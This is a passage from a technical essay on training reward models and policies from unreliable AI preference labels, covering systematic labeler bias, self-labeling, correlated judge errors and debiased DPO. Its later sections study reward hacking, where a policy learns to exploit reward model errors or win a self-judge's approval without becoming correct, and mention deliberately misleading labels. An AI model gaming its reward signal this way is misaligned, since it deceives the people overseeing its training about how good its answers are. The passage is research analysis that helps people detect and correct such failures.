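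The theorem makes this precise using neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same review. Let α now be the error rate of the labels in one true class. Let c measure how well the right labels connect to the wrong ones: any large enough share of the correctly labeled examples must have neighbors among at least c times that share of the wrongly labeled ones. If the student gives neighbors the same verdict and fits the labels well enough, its true error is at most

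(its disagreement with the labels) + α(1 − 1.5c).

If the student disagrees with fewer than 1.5cα of the labels, it is therefore sure to beat the labeler. Lang and colleagues tested this on movie reviews, using the two-word labeler and a linear classifier on sentence features.

| Class | Labeler's error | Student's disagreement | Limit, 1.5cα | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
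| Positive | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The student corrected most of the errors in the negative class, where the condition held, but did slightly worse than the labeler in the positive class, where it didn't. These are rough estimates, because finding the exact value of c is computationally intractable.

Suppose the labeler in World B prefers a long answer to a better short one. Expanding the short answer without adding facts and condensing the long one gives a neighbor that the labeler would label correctly. A student that follows quality prefers the same answer in both versions, so it can't fit the wrong label on one without getting the other wrong. A student that follows length can fit both labels by switching its preference, so the theorem doesn't protect against it.

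A student that cannot detect length could distinguish the 200 wrong labels from the 800 right ones only by memorizing individual pairs, so it would learn quality. To that student, World B's errors would be as random as World A's. Whether an error is systematic therefore depends partly on the student. A length-blind student is difficult to build, though, because longer answers also differ in wording, structure and how much they cover.

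In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) derive an exact split of the labeler's error for linear students with squared-error loss. The student inherits the part it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the labelers have an average squared error of 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

Whether errors are random or follow a pattern matters when the owner is choosing a labeler. With enough data, a labeler that is right on 70% of pairs but errs at random can train a student to order every pair correctly. World B's labeler is right on 80% of pairs and leaves the student at 80%. By Chowdhury and colleagues' measure, training on the 70% labeler's labels would take about six times as many pairs as training on clean labels. Li and Cai also show that weighting labelers by their own errors can give almost no weight to the one whose mistakes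 the student would filter out. But they prove that predictions on unlabeled data are not generally enough to identify that labeler, so the owner needs some trusted labels.

### Refining answers instead of optimizing preferences

The students discussed so far have mostly been classifiers or reward models. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied language models trained on example answers and preference labels that were both unreliable. Smaller models supplied the answers and labels for larger models, on tasks in math, database queries and safe instruction following.

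Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, still made the larger model more accurate than the small model that had written the examples. Adding DPO on the small model's comparisons then helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the larger model worse. On the math task, DPO did help when the comparisons were always correct, so the unreliable labels were a large part of the problem.

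Ye and colleagues trace the failure to DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the comparisons are unreliable, a weak penalty lets the model overfit to the labeler's mistakes. A strong penalty prevents that but also prevents the large changes needed to undo errors learned during fine-tuning.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to improve the example answers:

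1. Split the example answers into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half, so that it isn't repeating answers it has memorized.
3. Ask the labeler to compare each new answer with the existing one. Replace the existing answer if the labeler prefers the new one, changing at most 15% of the dataset per round.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the updated answers, then repeat.

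This method beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. A wrong comparison puts one worse answer into the dataset, and each new model starts without its predecessor's mistakes. The comparisons were still necessary, because replacing answers without them made the model worse.

The researchers also had people write 1,000 answers in one to two minutes each and compare responses in 30 to 60 seconds. Refinement again improved the model faster than DPO. But the results most resembled the simulations with reliable comparisons, so the time limit may not have made the comparisons very difficult.

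Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, so this is indirect evidence for an owner who is training a separate reward model. Refinement also doesn't stop errors from leaning the same way. World B's labeler would replace a short answer with any longer one, and the example answers would grow longer each round. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its theoretical framework, neither training on weak labels nor refining them reliably leads to the right answer, even with unlimited data.

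### How a small tilt reaches the policy

A labeler less extreme than World B's can still cause trouble. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider human raters whose judgments shift under sustained stress, perhaps toward responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They present this as a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, not a measured effect, but the arithmetic applies to any labeler that consistently errs in one direction.

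Suppose stress affects 20% of the labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of response. The overall shift is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so an evenly matched pair splits 53 to 47 instead of 50 to 50. A reward model that fits this split learns a reward gap of log(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12. The table applies the same calculation to length.

| Labeler's behavior on evenly matched pairs | Labels for the longer answer | Learned gap |
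|---|---|---|
| No errors | 50% | 0 |
| Flips 20% of labels at random | 50% | 0 |
| Leans 3 points toward length | 53% | 0.12 |
| Leans 7 points toward length | 57% | 0.28 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | Grows without limit |

A labeler that consistently favors one kind of response creates a preference where there was none, which random flips don't do, and training the policy can magnify it. The best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the favored response over the other by exp(gap / λ), where gap is the difference in reward between the two responses and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3 and a gap of 0.28 by about 16.

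Collecting more labels does not remove a systematic bias. Raters who share working conditions also make correlated errors, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 could carry as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation does not change the average bias, but it makes the bias harder to measure. With a single AI labeler, the same bias can affect every label.

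A small length bias is also easy to miss in an audit. With 200 human judgments on evenly matched pairs, an auditor can estimate how often the longer answer should win to within about 7 percentage points. Estimating it to within 3 points takes almost 1,100 judgments.

Some evidence suggests that real training amplifies such biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning greatly magnified a slight preference for longer responses in the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that features such as length and flattery had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained preference models' choices, but −0.12 with people's.

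### A shift that does almost no harm

Some consistent errors cancel out. If a judge scores responses separately and gives every response one point too many, scores of 7 and 5 become 8 and 6, and the preference label stays the same. The shift matters only if scores are also compared with a fixed threshold, such as LLM-jp-4's rule that the top score must be above 6. If the judge adds a point only to the longer response, the shift doesn't cancel.

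Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested a related kind of error. They trained a reward model on human comparisons with seven levels, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). In one test they moved ratings up or down one level at random, and in another they replaced ratings with random ones. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

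| Share of ratings changed | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every rating by one level did no measurable harm. This could turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it could not reverse a preference. Upward and downward moves were also equally likely, so they mostly averaged out. Replacing half the ratings at random reversed about 21% of clear preferences, close to World A's error rate, and lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.

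Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level moves "systematic shift noise" and say that their model absorbs systematic biases. The name is misleading because a coin flip decided the direction of each move. Their experiment doesn't test a labeler that always moves ratings one level toward the longer response, which would turn slight preferences for the shorter response into ties, and ties into preferences for the longer one.

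### Which patterns matter

An error pattern is most dangerous when it consistently favors one kind of response and the student can recognize that kind. By that standard, some of the biases from the audit are more serious than others.

| Pattern in the labeler's errors | Can a reward model learn it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Every response scores too high or too low | Nothing to learn, since the shift cancels | Little harm |
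| Preference for the response shown first | No, if the order was random | Acts like random noise |
| Mistakes on difficult questions | Partly | Student may improve, then copy |
| Preference for length, formatting or flattery | Yes, from the response itself | Student copies it and the policy may amplify it |

Position bias can cause many errors, but a reward model scores each response on its own, and its input doesn't include the order in which the labeler read them. If that order was random, the reward model can't learn the bias.

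A labeler's preference for its own style belongs in the last row, because style is visible in the text. The risk is even greater when the labeler and the student are the same model. For the data owner, this means using most of the trusted sample on biases visible in the responses, even if position bias causes more errors in total.

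## When a model labels its own outputs

A student that labels its own data has the labeler's bias from the start, whereas the student in the last section had to learn it from the labels. A self-labeling student can still learn something if the labeling step uses information that its own scores leave out.

### Labels taken from the student's own scores

In the simplest case, a reward model labels pairs with its own scores and then trains on those labels. Suppose it scores response A d points above response B, so that it gives A a probability p = σ(d) of being better. If it draws the label at random from that probability, it picks A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The gradient of the log loss with respect to d is −(1 − p) for a label that favors A and p for one that favors B. The expected gradient is therefore

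p × [−(1 − p)] + (1 − p) × p = 0.

The effects of the two possible labels cancel on average for every value of p, even on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. A single label still moves the gap up or down, so training adds random error but no information. Using p itself as a soft label leaves the gap unchanged.

Most pipelines instead label the higher-scoring response as the winner. Every label then widens the gap that produced it, so training makes the model more certain without ever changing its mind about a pair in isolation. *Sharpening* is the usual name for this effect, which *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) analyzes. Here is what happens to two pairs with different gaps:

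| Gap between the scores | Probability of the favored response | Loss on the model's own label | Pull toward a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

If each training step changes the gap by a tenth of the pull, the smaller gap grows from 0.2 to 2 in about 80 steps, which raises the probability from 55% to 88% without any new evidence.

Small-loss selection ranks the first pair ahead of the second, whether or not either label is right. The loss depends only on the size of the gap, so ranking by loss is the same as ranking by confidence. The cutoff at log 2 removes nothing, because the model's label always matches the response it scores higher. Reweighting by the student's confidence has the same problem. A student that judges by length would relabel the running example as World B's labeler does. This is even easier than copying a weak label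 stated in the prompt, since the student already uses the length rule.

Sharpening also occurs when a language model generates answers and is rewarded for giving its own most common one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the model's probability of giving the initial majority answer converges to 1, assuming that the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the best update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1, a majority answer with 40% probability would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three full updates. Actual training steps are smaller, but they also make the majority answer more likely, even if it is wrong.

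In one set of experiments, a small Qwen model trained on about 17,000 math problems at first did as well when rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer as when rewarded for matching the correct one. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings tested, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When the model was trained separately on each of 25 problems and rewarded for confidence instead of majority agreement, its most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong throughout in 22 cases.

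Sharpening can still be useful. Training on 128 problems or fewer didn't cause a collapse, and in one run the model improved on other math problems even though the majority answer was wrong for nearly all of its 32 training problems. He et al. suggest that small datasets change the model only locally, and that sharpening helps on new problems where the model's confidence already matches correctness. Self-labeling may therefore bring some benefit even when the labels are unreliable.

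### Shared bases and shared mistakes

Co-teaching needs networks that make different mistakes. In TREND, Huang and colleagues gave the networks different starting weights and data orders. This provides less variety when reward models share a pretrained base, because usually only a small scoring layer starts from random weights.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an error correlation of 0.36–0.39 between two Qwen judges with the same base model and different training seeds, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In the earlier co-teaching example, each network keeps 40 of World A's 200 wrong labels. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.37, both networks keep the same 20 wrong labels, instead of the 8 expected if their mistakes were independent.

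*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning on reward models. The study pretrained T5 five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs. But when one of them picked the best of many responses, models from the same pretraining run scored its picks higher than models from other runs did. This gap persisted in models with 3 billion parameters. A second fine-tuning run from the same pretrained model is therefore a poor check on the first, especially on the responses the first scores highest.

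Pairing two models with different architectures may help. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* tried pairing two copies of BERT with different dropout rates, but settled on BERT and a smaller network of another type to reduce confirmation bias. For a reward model, the equivalent would be adding a second model with a different pretrained base.

However, different base models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted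 for company and architecture.

More recent results are also discouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

A preference pair has only one wrong choice, so the useful measure is how often two judges err on the same pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested three frontier judges, from the GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 model lines, on 400 pairs. Each was right on 91–93% of them, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and a smaller open-weight judge was only 0.07. But the open-weight judges were much less accurate, so adding them did not always improve the majority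 vote. On this dataset, the majority vote of the three frontier judges was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven judges.

Correlation matters even more when the labeler and the student share a base model. Suppose each misjudges 20% of 1,000 pairs, and the owner keeps only the pairs where the student agrees with the label. The table applies the measured correlations to this case.

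| Relationship between labeler and student | Error correlation | Pairs kept | Wrong labels kept | Share of kept labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 680 | 40 | 94% |
| Different models, on average | 0.24 | 757 | 78 | 90% |
| Same base, different seeds | 0.37 | 798 | 99 | 88% |
| As correlated as the three frontier judges | 0.56 | 859 | 130 | 85% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |

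Agreement provides no information in the last row, even though it looks most reassuring there. The owner could mistake the rising number of kept pairs for a sign of clean data.

Adding more judges from the same model family helps little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online products, found that judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Correlated errors also make unanimous agreement weaker evidence that a label is correct. All nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* agreed on 319 of 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on about 9% of those, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

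### Judges that favor their own answers

A model that prefers its own answer to another model's may be biased, or its answer may be better. To separate bias from quality, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had different models judge the same answers (*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, 2026). Eight current models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them.

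Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked those same answers. The difference averaged 1.22 places in a list of eight and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models' names reduced the average by only 0.09, so the judges don't seem to need an explicit label to favor their own work. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the results don't show which judge's ranking is closest to expert opinion.

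Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar bias toward related models. They compared how often a model family's answers won with a judge from that family and with judges from three other families. No judge rated its own outputs. The win rate was higher with the same-family judge, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 each for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. The average of 6.7 points is close to the 7-point bias toward length in the last section, which was enough to multiply a policy's odds by about 16.

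The measured bias depends heavily on the comparison used. If Awuni and colleagues had compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen would have looked strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased. But that measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of a family's answers. An earlier study, *Play Favorites* (2025), found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral, so the bias may also depend on the models and the task.

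Familiarity may be part of the explanation. Judges in Awuni and colleagues' study gave same-family text about twice the probability per token that they gave other text, and controlling for this difference reduced the same-family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, but it suggests that a model labeling two of its own responses may still favor the one it finds more probable, which is the one it was already more likely to write.

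In the extreme version, the reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses this reward in its theory of repeated self-training. Each update shifts probability toward responses that were already likely, so this is sharpening again. It improves the answers only if likely responses tend to be good.

### Repeated rounds of generating, judging and training

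Self-rewarding language models repeatedly write several responses to each prompt, judge those responses, and train on the resulting preferences with DPO. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that they start with a small amount of human-written data that teaches both answering and judging. Meta-rewarding models also compare their own judgments and train on the better ones, which can improve their judging.

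The zero-gradient result does not rule out progress here, because the labels no longer come from the score that DPO trains. A prompt that asks the model to check an answer can draw on knowledge that it didn't use when writing the answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage with the generation–verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps after judging them − accuracy of all its answers.

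Suppose a model judges its own answers and keeps only some of them. If 40% of all its answers are right but 55% of the kept answers are right, the gap is 15 points, and training on the kept answers can raise the model's accuracy toward 55%. If the gap is zero, judging has not improved the data.

Checking a completed sudoku grid is much easier than solving one. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of small puzzles but gained 17 points by filtering its own answers. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing, probably because it couldn't check the grids reliably. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognize the right answer either, and on factual questions filtering added less than one point at every model size.

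Even on school math problems, where judging did help, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, and the models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. Song, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognize rare correct answers, so training removed them.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that small models can be poor judges of their own work. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters often changed correct solutions into wrong ones in response to its own feedback. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with correct feedback.

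He and colleagues had more lasting success with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The arithmetic is easy to check. An instruction-tuned Qwen model improved from just above 60% accuracy to over 80% by judging its own solutions. With the base version, this method worked with only one of the two judging prompts they tried. In another run, the judge's accuracy fell after about 200 steps, apparently because the policy had begun to exploit it, but then recovered.

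Self-judging can also work alongside a reliable reward. In *StraTA* (2026), an AI agent judged the steps of its own work while a separate reward measured whether it completed the task. Agreement between its judgments and GPT-5.5's rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over 50 training steps. GPT-5.5 is only another AI judge, but the task reward did not depend on either model's judgments. The self-judgments also had a small weight, which limited the harm from wrong judgments.

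Without such an anchor, the judge's approval can rise without any improvement in the answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on math problems using their own verdicts as the reward, with written reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that passed the judge rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Math answers are normally easy to check, but that helps only if the judge checks them instead of reacting to how convincing they look.

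Preference labels are harder still, because there is often no correct answer to check against. Even so, a biased judge may help at first. In the running example, the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, so choosing the longer one is much better than choosing at random. But once the policy writes mostly long answers, later rounds compare long answers with even longer ones. If the extra length is now unrelated to quality, the labels are no better than chance, yet the policy's answers keep getting longer.

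A small bias can compound quickly over these rounds. Suppose that long and short answers are equally good and equally common, but the judge prefers the long one 53% of the time. With the penalty strength of 0.1 used in the last section, one round multiplies the odds of a long answer by 3.3. If each round starts from the previous policy and the judge's bias stays the same, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 77% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three.

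*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports a length bias in a model that used its own DPO scores to label new pairs. The winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. With a length penalty subtracted from the scores, the winning responses were on average 21 characters shorter than the losing ones.

### When the policy finds the reward model's errors

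Besides inheriting errors from its labels, the policy can learn to exploit reward model errors that rarely affected the training pairs. Training rewards the policy for any response that scores highly, whether the response is good or the reward model overrates it.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) uses two rewards to describe the problem. R is the proxy reward available for training, and R* is the true reward, which nobody can measure directly. The difference R − R* is how much the proxy overrates a response. If a model can predict this difference accurately, training on R may teach it to exploit the errors systematically. Anthropic compares this to a student who learns to write answers that a less capable teacher will mark as correct, even when the student knows they are wrong.

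In World B, R − R* is easy to predict because it depends on length. A policy that shares a base model with its labeler may also predict subtler errors, since the two have similar knowledge and gaps. Deliberately misleading labels would be even harder to handle, because the model that wrote them could choose errors that are hard for an audit to detect.

The policy can exploit an error without understanding it. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's responses contain a confident but irrelevant citation. About 20 of every 1,000 random pairs then include such a response. If the labeler prefers the response with the citation in those pairs, a reward model can learn to give the citation extra reward.

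The effect on the policy depends on the size of that extra reward. The table uses the last section's formula for the best policy, again with λ = 0.1, and assumes that responses with and without the citation would otherwise get the same reward.

| Extra reward for the citation | Share of the trained policy's responses with the citation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
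| 1.0 | 99.6% |

An error in 2% of the training pairs can therefore affect almost every response that users see. Ordinary accuracy tests would barely reveal it, because even a reward model that got all those pairs wrong would lose only 2 percentage points of accuracy. A random trusted sample of 200 pairs would contain about four such pairs.

Choosing the best of several samples can have a similar effect without further training. There is a 47% chance that at least one of 64 responses from the starting model has the citation, and that response is chosen if the reward model overrates the citation enough.

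One possible defense is to average several reward models, so that an error in one has less influence. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this works better than using a single model, and that it works best when the models come from different pretraining runs. But averaging did not remove errors that all the models shared. Policies trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers.

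Using judges from different companies has the same limitation. The wrong answers in Zhou's experiment also fooled judges from other model families, and 55% of those answers passed even when judges from three families all had to approve. Training directly against the combined verdict did not fix the problem.

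## Using a trusted sample to remove bias and test the result

A sample of checked labels can remove the errors that AI judges share, which adding more judges does not do. The owner has both the AI's verdict and a person's for each of the 200 pairs in the audit, and can use them to measure the labeler's bias without knowing its cause. The owner also needs checked pairs that were not used in training to test the finished student fairly.

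### Debiased DPO

In February 2026, Xia and colleagues proposed a training loss that uses both verdicts:

1. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on all the pairs with AI labels.
2. On the trusted pairs, compute the loss once with the AI's labels and once with the human labels. The average difference is the estimated bias.
3. Subtract the bias from the first loss and train on the result.

In symbols,

debiased loss = L(AI labels, all pairs) − [L(AI labels, trusted pairs) − L(human labels, trusted pairs)].

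If the trusted pairs are a random sample of the data, the two AI terms cancel on average and only the loss on human labels remains. This holds for any pattern of errors, even if the labeler is always wrong on some kind of pair, so the owner doesn't need to know the error rate or list suspected biases.

The correction is simple with the log loss. Let h be the student's score for the response the person chose minus its score for the other response. A trusted pair adds ℓ(−h) − ℓ(h) = h to the bias if the AI disagreed with the person, and nothing if it agreed. In World B, the AI and the person disagree on a fifth of the trusted pairs. The table compares a student that scores the better answer 3 points higher in every pair with one that scores the longer answer 3 points higher.

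| Student in World B | Loss on AI labels | Estimated bias | Debiased loss | Loss with all labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better answer | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Prefers the longer answer | 0.05 | −0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The debiased loss favors the right student, whereas the robust loss with a single error rate favored the wrong one.

However, a large student can achieve a low debiased loss without learning quality. Each trusted pair on which the AI was wrong contributes −h/200, which falls without limit as the gap h grows. A student could memorize the 40 such pairs, push each gap to 10, and still prefer the longer answer everywhere else. Its debiased loss would be about −1.95, far below the 0.05 of the student that learned quality. Xia and colleagues' theorem avoids this by assuming bounded rewards and a policy class of limited complexity. In practice, the owner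 should limit the size of the gaps and monitor the loss on trusted pairs held out of training.

### What the method assumes about the trusted sample

The method assumes little about the AI's errors, but it relies on two assumptions about the trusted pairs. The trusted labels must reflect the preferences the owner wants the student to learn. If the checkers also favor long answers, debiasing moves the student toward the checkers' bias. The same AI labeler must also judge the trusted pairs, using the same prompt as for the rest of the data.

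The trusted pairs must also represent the AI-labeled data. An owner who checked only pairs where the shorter answer was better would find World B's labeler wrong every time, and would subtract a bias five times too large. Oversampling suspicious pairs is fine if the owner gives them less weight in the correction.

Trusted pairs from another dataset may contain responses by a different model. Xia and colleagues then weight each trusted pair by a density ratio:

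w = [p₁(A) / p₂(A)] × [p₁(B) / p₂(B)],

where p₁ is the probability of a response under the model that wrote the AI-labeled responses, and p₂ is its probability under the model that wrote the trusted ones. These weights can become extreme. If every token of a 200-token response is 2% likelier under the first model, the ratio for that response is 52, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 2,750. A few pairs could then dominate the correction. Drawing the trusted pairs at random from the owner's own data makes every weight 1.

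### Results for debiased DPO

In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and then restored the true labels on a fifth of the pairs. In one test, the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote the AI labels and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stood in for the human labeler. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. Plain DPO used both the AI and human labels for training and treated them as equally reliable.

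| Task | Source of errors | Plain DPO | Debiased DPO | DPO on correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

These are win rates and can be compared only within a row. Debiasing closed 77–92% of the gap between plain DPO and training on correct labels when the errors were random, but 60% when they came from a real model. In the real-model test, the larger Qwen3 model also judged the final responses, so the result shows agreement with that model and not necessarily with people.

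The experiments leave out an important baseline, DPO on the human-labeled fifth alone. Without it, we can't tell how much the AI labels contributed after debiasing. Xia and colleagues also tested debiased identity preference optimization, which does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. Giving the human labels extra weight raised this method's win rate on summaries from 71.7% to 77.6%, so the standard correction may rely too much on the AI labels.

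*ABC-Align* (2026) applies a similar correction to reward models, using human labels for 1–10% of the training pairs. Its main tests flip 5–20% of the other labels at random. It calls the resulting labeler unbiased, but random flips still bias the log loss because they shrink the gaps the student learns. It also tests a real labeler that disagrees with people mostly about style, which is closer to World B.

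### Valid is not the same as precise

Debiasing makes an estimate valid, but the AI labels improve its precision only if they carry information about the human labels. Prediction-powered inference, the statistical method behind debiased DPO, makes this easy to calculate. To estimate how often people prefer the longer answer, the owner would use

estimate = (human rate on trusted pairs) + λ × [(AI rate on all pairs) − (AI rate on trusted pairs)].

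The original method sets λ to 1, and a later version estimates the best λ from the trusted pairs. In World B the AI picks the longer answer 100% of the time in both sets, so the term in brackets is zero for any λ. The AI labels therefore have no effect on the estimate, which is the human rate on the 200 trusted pairs, 80% plus or minus 5.5 points.

The table compares World B with two labelers that make random errors, assuming 200 trusted pairs and an unlimited supply of AI labels. The trusted pairs alone give a margin of 5.5 points in every row.

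| Labeler | Rate from AI labels alone | Margin with λ = 1 | Margin with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| World B | 100% | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| World A, 20% random errors | 68% | 6.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 5% random errors | 77% | 3.1 points | 2.9 points |

Even in World A, the full correction is slightly worse than ignoring the AI labels. With the best λ (0.44), the AI labels are worth about 72 extra human labels.

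The owner also has to estimate λ, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that doing so can add more error than the AI labels remove. For normally distributed data, the tuned method helps only if the correlation between AI and human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels. The threshold is 0.07 with 200 trusted labels and 0.24 with 20, so correcting many small groups separately is risky. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) adds that AI labels are rarely equally good on all inputs, so including more of them can make an estimate worse.

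Xia and colleagues' theorem seems more optimistic, but it gives only an upper bound on the error, and in World B the actual gain is zero. If ν is the rate at which the AI and people disagree, the part of the bound that depends on the n human labels is proportional to √(ν/n), instead of √(1/n) for human labels alone. At ν = 0.2, this makes that part as small with 200 human labels as it would be with 1,000 human labels alone.

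Even with debiasing, adding the AI labels can make training worse than using the human labels alone. In the earlier example of an undecided student that scores answers on length and quality, World B's AI labels pull the student toward length with a strength of 0.5 and toward quality with a strength of 0.3. Debiasing corrects these to 0.3 and 0.5, each with a margin of about 0.055. The 200 human labels alone give the same pull toward length with the same margin, but they give a pull toward quality of exactly 0.5, with no margin, because the better answer has higher quality in every pair.

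### Estimating an error matrix

An older approach uses the trusted labels to estimate a table of error rates. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, call their version gold loss correction:

1. Train a classifier to predict the untrusted labels.
2. For each true class in the trusted sample, average the classifier's predicted label probabilities. The averages form that class's row of the table.
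3. Train a new classifier with forward correction on the untrusted examples and the ordinary loss on the trusted ones.

Step 2 assumes that the true label gives no further information about the untrusted label once the content is known. This is reasonable for an AI labeler, which sees the content but not the true label. Averaging probabilities works better than counting the classifier's single best guesses, because those guesses understate how varied the errors are.

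When the noise flipped labels to the opposite class, using trusted labels for 5% of a set of film-review sentences cut the average error across all noise levels from 50.2% to 24.9%. Most of that gain comes from noise levels above one half, where the trusted labels make it possible to detect that the others are mostly wrong. When the noise replaced labels with random ones, which can't make them mostly wrong, the error fell only from 27.5% to 24.2%.

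In the test closest to AI labeling, a student model learned from a weak classifier's labels, which were wrong on 60% of CIFAR-10 images. With 1% of the labels trusted, gold loss correction lowered the student's error only from 28.3% to 26.9%. With 10% trusted, it lowered the error from 25.9% to 19.2%. The uncorrected student did surprisingly well because the researchers sampled the labels at a high temperature, which made many of the errors random.

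In World B, the result depends on how the owner records the verdicts. If the categories are "first" and "second", the table shows a 20% error rate for both classes, and forward correction fails again. If they are "longer" and "shorter", both rows show that the label is always "longer". The corrected student then predicts every untrusted label with certainty, whatever probability it assigns to each answer being better, so those labels have no effect on training. It learns only from the 200 trusted pairs, which is the right outcome. But the owner has to suspect length before choosing those categories, whereas debiased DPO doesn't require that guess. CleanRM avoids choosing categories by estimating separate error rates for each response.

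### A few verified points among many untrusted ones

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study learning when only a share α of the data is genuine and the rest could be anything, even data an adversary chose. If α is one half or less, several answers may fit equally well. Their algorithm therefore produces a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to right, and the learner uses a small verified sample to choose among them. They point out that untrusted data can't reduce the need for verified data without some assumption about it, and they assume that the genuine share is a random sample from the true distribution.

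World B fails that condition even though 80% of its labels are correct. In a random sample of correctly labeled pairs, the shorter answer would win about a fifth of the time, but in World B it never wins. So no large subset of the data counts as genuine, and α is effectively zero. In World A, the 800 correct labels are a random sample, so α is 0.8.

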